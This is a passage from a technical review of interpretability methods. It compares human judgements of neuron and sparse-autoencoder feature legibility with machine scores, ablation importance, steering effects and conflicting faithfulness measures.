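| MAIA | 0.072 | 0.112 |

Linear Explanations came first in both columns. The team thinks it did best because the other methods rely mainly on the strongest activations, so their labels are often too specific to describe weaker ones. The language-model methods also varied more in quality and are slow. MAIA would take about 255 hours to label the ResNet-50 layer, compared with about five minutes for CLIP-Dissect.

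The second column may overstate the lead of Linear Explanations, because it combines human answers with SigLIP's estimates and the winning version of the method also uses SigLIP to fit its labels. With human answers only, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant in either network, although its leads over the other three methods were. The team had also used SigLIP scores to choose the five methods.

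All the correlations are low, partly because the workers often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16, while three of the researchers scored 0.77 on images from the trial run. Some labels were also impossible to apply, such as MAIA's "Undetermined Selectivity". Many neurons in ResNet-50 also seem to be polysemantic, such as one that is active on both trains and invertebrates. In ViT-B-16, a few neurons had correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to be active only on mountain goats and ibexes.

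### What the forced choice leaves out

The workers in this study judged images from the whole range of activations, which participants in the forced-choice task usually don't see. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on dogs' snouts, 6 on car wheels and 0 on everything else. Its strongest images all show dogs and its weakest show neither dogs nor wheels, so participants can get every trial right without learning that the unit responds to wheels. Borowski and colleagues mention this criticism of synthetic images, which may miss anything that produces only 70% of the maximum activation. The same criticism applies equally to photographs with extreme activations. Less extreme queries would show that participants hadn't learned about the wheels, but participants would still need references from the middle of the range to learn about them.

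In two newer studies, people predict where a feature is active instead of comparing two images. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, gave people a feature visualisation and maps of the important regions, and asked them to predict where an SAE feature would be active in a new image. Features from models trained without labels, and from large general-purpose models, were consistently harder to predict than features from models trained on labelled images. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, add a second task, describing what the feature represents. Someone who matches whole dogs could pass the forced choice between two images but would do badly at locating a snout, so these tasks can reveal vague ideas that the forced choice misses.

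Neither kind of task involves the unit's effect on the output, so participants could score 100% on a unit that, like the French neuron, has no outgoing connections. Colin and colleagues separately measured each unit's importance by multiplying its activation by the derivative of the network's output with respect to that activation. By this measure, dictionary features were about as important as the matching neurons in ResNet-50 and slightly more important in VGG16. The measure has the same limits as others based on derivatives, and it captures only the size of the effect. To test whether people understand what a unit does, researchers would have to show them an image and ask how the network's answer would change if the unit were switched off.

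## Where human judgement and quantitative criteria agree and differ

Collecting people's answers is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues needed over 130,000 answers to test 767 units in nine image networks, and a single network can have many thousands of units. Several teams have therefore built measures that predict how well people would do on such tests. With scores for enough units, researchers can also check whether the network relies on the units that people find easy to interpret.

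### Machine substitutes for participants

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, scored a unit by how much its most strongly activating images resemble one another:

$$\text{index} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\text{sim}(x_j, x_k).$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_M$ are the $M = 5$ dataset images that most activate the unit. The similarity usually comes from LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in a trained image network. A unit whose top images are five dogs scores higher than one whose top images are two dogs, a bus and two teapots.

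Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against people by applying it to the forced-choice test, in which participants pick the query image that activates a unit more. LPIPS picked the query closest to any of the nine strongly activating reference images. In early layers of ResNet-50, its choices predicted the participants' choices with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance, but agreement was weaker in later layers. This comparison validates the simulated choices rather than the index itself. They preferred the index because simulated accuracy was often at its maximum, so it couldn't be used to distinguish between units.

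They then applied the index to an early layer of a different ResNet-50, where directions found by clustering the activations scored higher than single neurons. In the simulated test, the directions' lead was largest when similarity meant having the same average colour, so part of their advantage may come from each cluster collecting images of one colour.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) came much closer to the human results with the machine interpretability score, which they introduced in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* and developed in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images, and let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the right and wrong queries. Write $s(q, E)$ for the average similarity between a query and a set of references. The score compares how strongly each query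 leans towards $E^+$:

$$\Delta = \big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)\big] - \big[s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-)\big], \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\alpha}}.$$

The value $p$ estimates the chance of a correct choice, and the unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials. The similarities come from DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how alike two images are. Only $\alpha = 0.16$ was fitted to the human scores. The published formula multiplies $\Delta$ by $\alpha$, but then no score could exceed 0.66, and some units score 0.99, so $\alpha$ presumably divides $\Delta$, as shown here. For example, if the right query has similarities of 0.6 to $E^+$ and 0.3 to $E^-$, and the wrong one has 0.3 and 0.4, then $\Delta = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$ and $p \approx 0.92$.

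The machine score had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual units. Even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because each unit had only about 30 answers. For the average scores of whole networks, the correlation was 0.98. To test predictions made in advance, the team chose the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of two networks, and recruited 236 new participants. People did better than usual on the high-scoring units and worse on the low-scoring ones, and the correlation was 0.85. Leaving out the middle of the range tends to raise a correlation, so this figure isn't evidence that the score works better on new units.

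The score measures only resemblance, with no description of what the unit responds to, yet it predicts participants' accuracy at the forced choice about as well as the human data allow. Participants may also be relying on resemblance, such as by matching dogs with dogs without noticing the snouts. A machine that predicts people's success at this task also shares the task's weaknesses.

The score makes much larger comparisons possible. Across more than 70 million units in 835 image models, the models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. In a ResNet-50 that the team trained, the average score was above chance before training, rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, and then declined as the network became more accurate. The team suggests that the network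 learns simple detectors first, such as ones for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones. An exploratory test found no systematic difference between a layer's own units and the features of two kinds of SAE, whereas people in the study by Colin and colleagues did better with dictionary features. The two studies used different dictionaries, so both results may be right.

For text, a language-model scorer takes the place of human judges. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, reports that GPT-5-mini matched people's answers 97.3% of the time in this role, with a correlation of 0.74. If both figures describe the same yes-or-no answers, and people and the model answered yes about equally often, only about 5% of the answers were yes. Always answering no would then have matched people about 95% of the time, so the correlation is more informative than the agreement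 rate.

Agreement on that task doesn't guarantee that a high score is right. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested features on newly generated passages meant to activate them. Eight features with explanation scores above 0.9 had a sensitivity of zero, though the way the passages began may have caused this for three of them. Other features responded reliably to new passages but had explanation scores of 0.6 or less, yet tended to look interpretable to a reader.

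### Selective units and important units

The question of whether readable units matter is older than these scores. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly a unit prefers one class of images:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 6 on one class and 2 elsewhere has a selectivity of 0.5. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss rose.

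In a small network for handwritten digits, the units' selectivity and importance had a rank correlation of only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. In an ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods built around highly selective units may be misleading.

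However, overall loss can hide a unit's importance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit barely changes average accuracy, but found that it often sharply reduces accuracy on a few classes. For example, removing a unit that responded to beds made the network much worse at recognizing bed-related classes. If one of 1,000 equally common classes loses 30 percentage points of accuracy, the average falls by only 0.03 points.

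Removing units one at a time can also miss redundancy, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that it can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results show that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that learning it can impair them. These results concern what networks need to learn, so a network trained without the penalty may still depend on its selective units.

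Class selectivity is also a poor measure of legibility. A unit that is active on all fur has an obvious label but low class selectivity, because many classes of animal have fur. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not measure selectivity for such features.

### Explanation scores and causal effects

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's detection score, which rates the explanations of its features, with its steering score. The steering score is the harmonic mean of three ratings from a language model, for whether the text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. Kendall's rank coefficient between the two scores was 0.30. If there were no ties, this would mean that the SAE with the higher detection score also had the higher steering score in 65% of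 pairs.

The relation was stronger for the sparsest SAEs, with a coefficient of 0.54 at about 50 active features per token. It was absent or slightly negative at 520 and above. The comparison is between whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether the readable features within a dictionary steer better than the others.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Steering improved, but it no longer correlated with the explanation scores. They take this as evidence that readability is irrelevant for the most effective features. In their outline of the method, however, they describe correlating the explanation scores with the *gain* from selection. If so, a coefficient of zero would mean that selection helps readable and unreadable dictionaries about equally.

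Arad and colleagues compared individual features using two scores. The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its direction promotes most. The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the promoted tokens more likely. In two Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third showed the reverse. Removing features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average steering score at one layer from 0.293 to 0.546 out of 2.

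A feature with a low input score can still be legible. The feature that promotes "hair" has an input score of zero, which means only that it is active on different words from the ones it promotes. People might find a clear pattern in the words it is active on.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tests linear probes that predict a behaviour from feature activations. Such a probe also implies how removing a feature should change that behaviour. Among ablations that had any effect, the probes got the direction of the change right in 17% to 35% of cases, below the 50% expected by chance. Predictions from the model's own gradients were right in 91% to 97%. The probes test how well features track a behaviour rather than how easily people can read them, but researchers often use such evidence to choose which features to label. *SAEScientist-Bench*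 (2026), which has AI agents search dictionaries for features, reports a similar pattern. Several agents found features that separated two sets of texts almost perfectly, but very few of these features steered the model reliably.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes one way this can happen. An SAE may learn exactly the right direction for a known feature while its encoder fails to activate that dictionary entry when the feature is present, so setting the entry to zero removes nothing. In another case from the same audit, the test was at fault. The learned direction pointed opposite to the feature, so trying to switch the feature on pushed the output below a ReLU's threshold, and the measured effect was exactly zero.

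### A basis that passes one test and not the other

The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) selects directions for their effect, without also selecting for legibility. In the networks that add numbers, Bushnaq and colleagues checked 30 features in each trained copy and found the following numbers of clean, single-frequency features.

| Basis | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
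| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| Principal components | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 |

LIB had no lead in legibility outside the fifth copy, although it had fewer irrelevant features and often needed fewer edges. The count of single-frequency features is an imperfect measure of legibility, since Bushnaq and colleagues expect single frequencies mainly before the attention layer. Later features may need to mix frequencies.

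GPT-2 small has no such known algorithm, so the researchers had to read examples. Feature 109 in the sixth block has "Hawk" and surnames beginning with H among its top examples, while its most negative examples are mostly the token "cos". Someone who saw only these extremes could easily write a label, but it would fail on the intermediate activations. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that outliers dominate the extremes, and suggest testing labels on specially written prompts and on more examples from the middle of the range.

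They also say that SAE features seem easier to read than LIB features, but call this a subjective impression. This may be because an SAE feature is inactive on most text, so its label has fewer intermediate values to explain. The criteria also give different results for Jacobian SAEs, whose interactions are much sparser than those of ordinary SAEs but whose explanation scores are about the same.

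### Two faithfulness measures, opposite rankings

Legibility and use are different properties, so it isn't surprising to find one without the other. But measures can disagree even when all of them are meant to measure faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study explanations of a single prediction that give each part of the input an importance score or pick out a few parts as the reason. They call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for some prediction, the measures rank two explanations in opposite orders.

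Two common measures for explanations that pick out words are

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}).$$

Here $s$ is the probability of the predicted class, $x_R$ is the text with only the chosen words, and $x_{\setminus R}$ is the text without them. A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, because the chosen words alone support the prediction, and high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on them.

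Suppose a model classifies the review "dull, not good" as negative with probability 0.9. The probabilities for shortened versions are invented.

| Explanation | Probability with only this word | Probability without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| "not" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sufficiency favours "dull" because the word is negative by itself. Comprehensiveness favours "not" because removing it leaves "dull, good", which is ambiguous, while removing "dull" leaves "not good", which is still clearly negative. The two measures disagree even though neither contains a mistake. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two and a third measure, infidelity, all conflict with one another in this way. Infidelity tests whether importance scores predict how perturbing the input changes the output.

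They trace the conflicts to three choices: which inputs to compare, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. In their view, requiring an explanation to represent the model accurately doesn't settle these choices, so an evaluator has to justify them by the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice of principal reasons that American law requires lenders to send when they refuse credit.

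The proofs concern attributions to inputs, and the framework excludes evaluations that intervene on the model itself, so the proofs don't apply directly to units. But the same conflict can arise when an experimenter ablates units. With the two redundant French detectors from the earlier example, removing one changes nothing, so it looks unimportant, but keeping it and removing the other also changes nothing, so it looks sufficient. The three choices also have counterparts in an interchange intervention, where the experimenter picks the pairs of inputs, decides whether to count changed answers or measure the margin, and averages the results.

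The idea of a single, incompletely specified requirement applies less well here. Makelov and Wu disagreed about how to measure the same thing, the effect of a direction on the output. A high IoU, by contrast, supports a claim about which inputs activate a neuron or feature, while a null ablation counts against a claim about its role in the model. Both results may be right, and a better definition of faithfulness wouldn't reconcile them.

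### Legible or not, used or not

Units can have either property without the other.

| | Used by later layers | Little or no sign of use |
|---|---|---|
| **Legible** | The direction for animals and vehicles in the CIFAR-10 networks, where correcting its value raised accuracy | Highly selective units in the digit network whose removal hardly changed the loss |
| **Not legible** | Feature 109 in GPT-2 small, which LIB keeps because the next layer responds to it | A random direction among the 2,304 or more dimensions of layer 8 in GPT-2 small that nothing later reads |

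Some of these placements are less certain than others. The selective digit units may have had backups, so only the imaginary French neuron with no outgoing weights is certain to be legible and unused. The evidence that the model uses feature 109 comes from average derivatives rather than an intervention. Nobody has tested whether people can interpret the random direction, although a mixture of thousands of neurons is unlikely to make sense. A feature's placement also depends on the test. The output score of Arad and colleagues' "primary" feature suggests that the model doesn't use it, but strongly amplifying the feature made the model write "school".

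Researchers draw different lessons from such cases. Zimmermann and colleagues, in presenting the machine score, argue that the goal is for people to understand the network better, whatever tools they use. On this view, a small edge count or a large ablation effect is valuable only if it leads to something people can understand. LIB's features in GPT-2 support this view, because selecting directions by their effect produced features the researchers couldn't interpret.

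But understanding a unit and understanding a network are different goals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation}),$$

where the person predicts the *model's* behaviour on new inputs. If people are right 60% of the time without the explanation and 75% with it, the usefulness is 0.15. The label of the French neuron would let people predict the neuron perfectly, but its usefulness would be zero, because the neuron doesn't affect what the model does. So even a measure centred on people gives no credit for legibility alone.

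This favours the opposing position, that legibility misleads until someone has shown that the network uses the feature. The probes studied by Guo and colleagues show why it is risky to infer an effect from activations. But the requirement can be too strict if one ablation with no effect is enough to dismiss a unit. The bed unit would then look unimportant when judged by average accuracy, and so would each of two redundant detectors when ablated alone. A readable unit with no effect on the model's output can still help someone who only wants to detect French text, but its label is misleading in an explanation of that output.

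Explanations of that kind need evidence that the model uses the feature, but that evidence doesn't have to come first. The order depends mostly on how much work each step takes. Arad and colleagues' output score requires one run of the model per feature, which is probably less work than writing and testing a label, so it makes sense to screen a large dictionary for effects and then try to interpret the features that remain. However, such a screen detects only the effects it measures, and this one would have discarded "primary".
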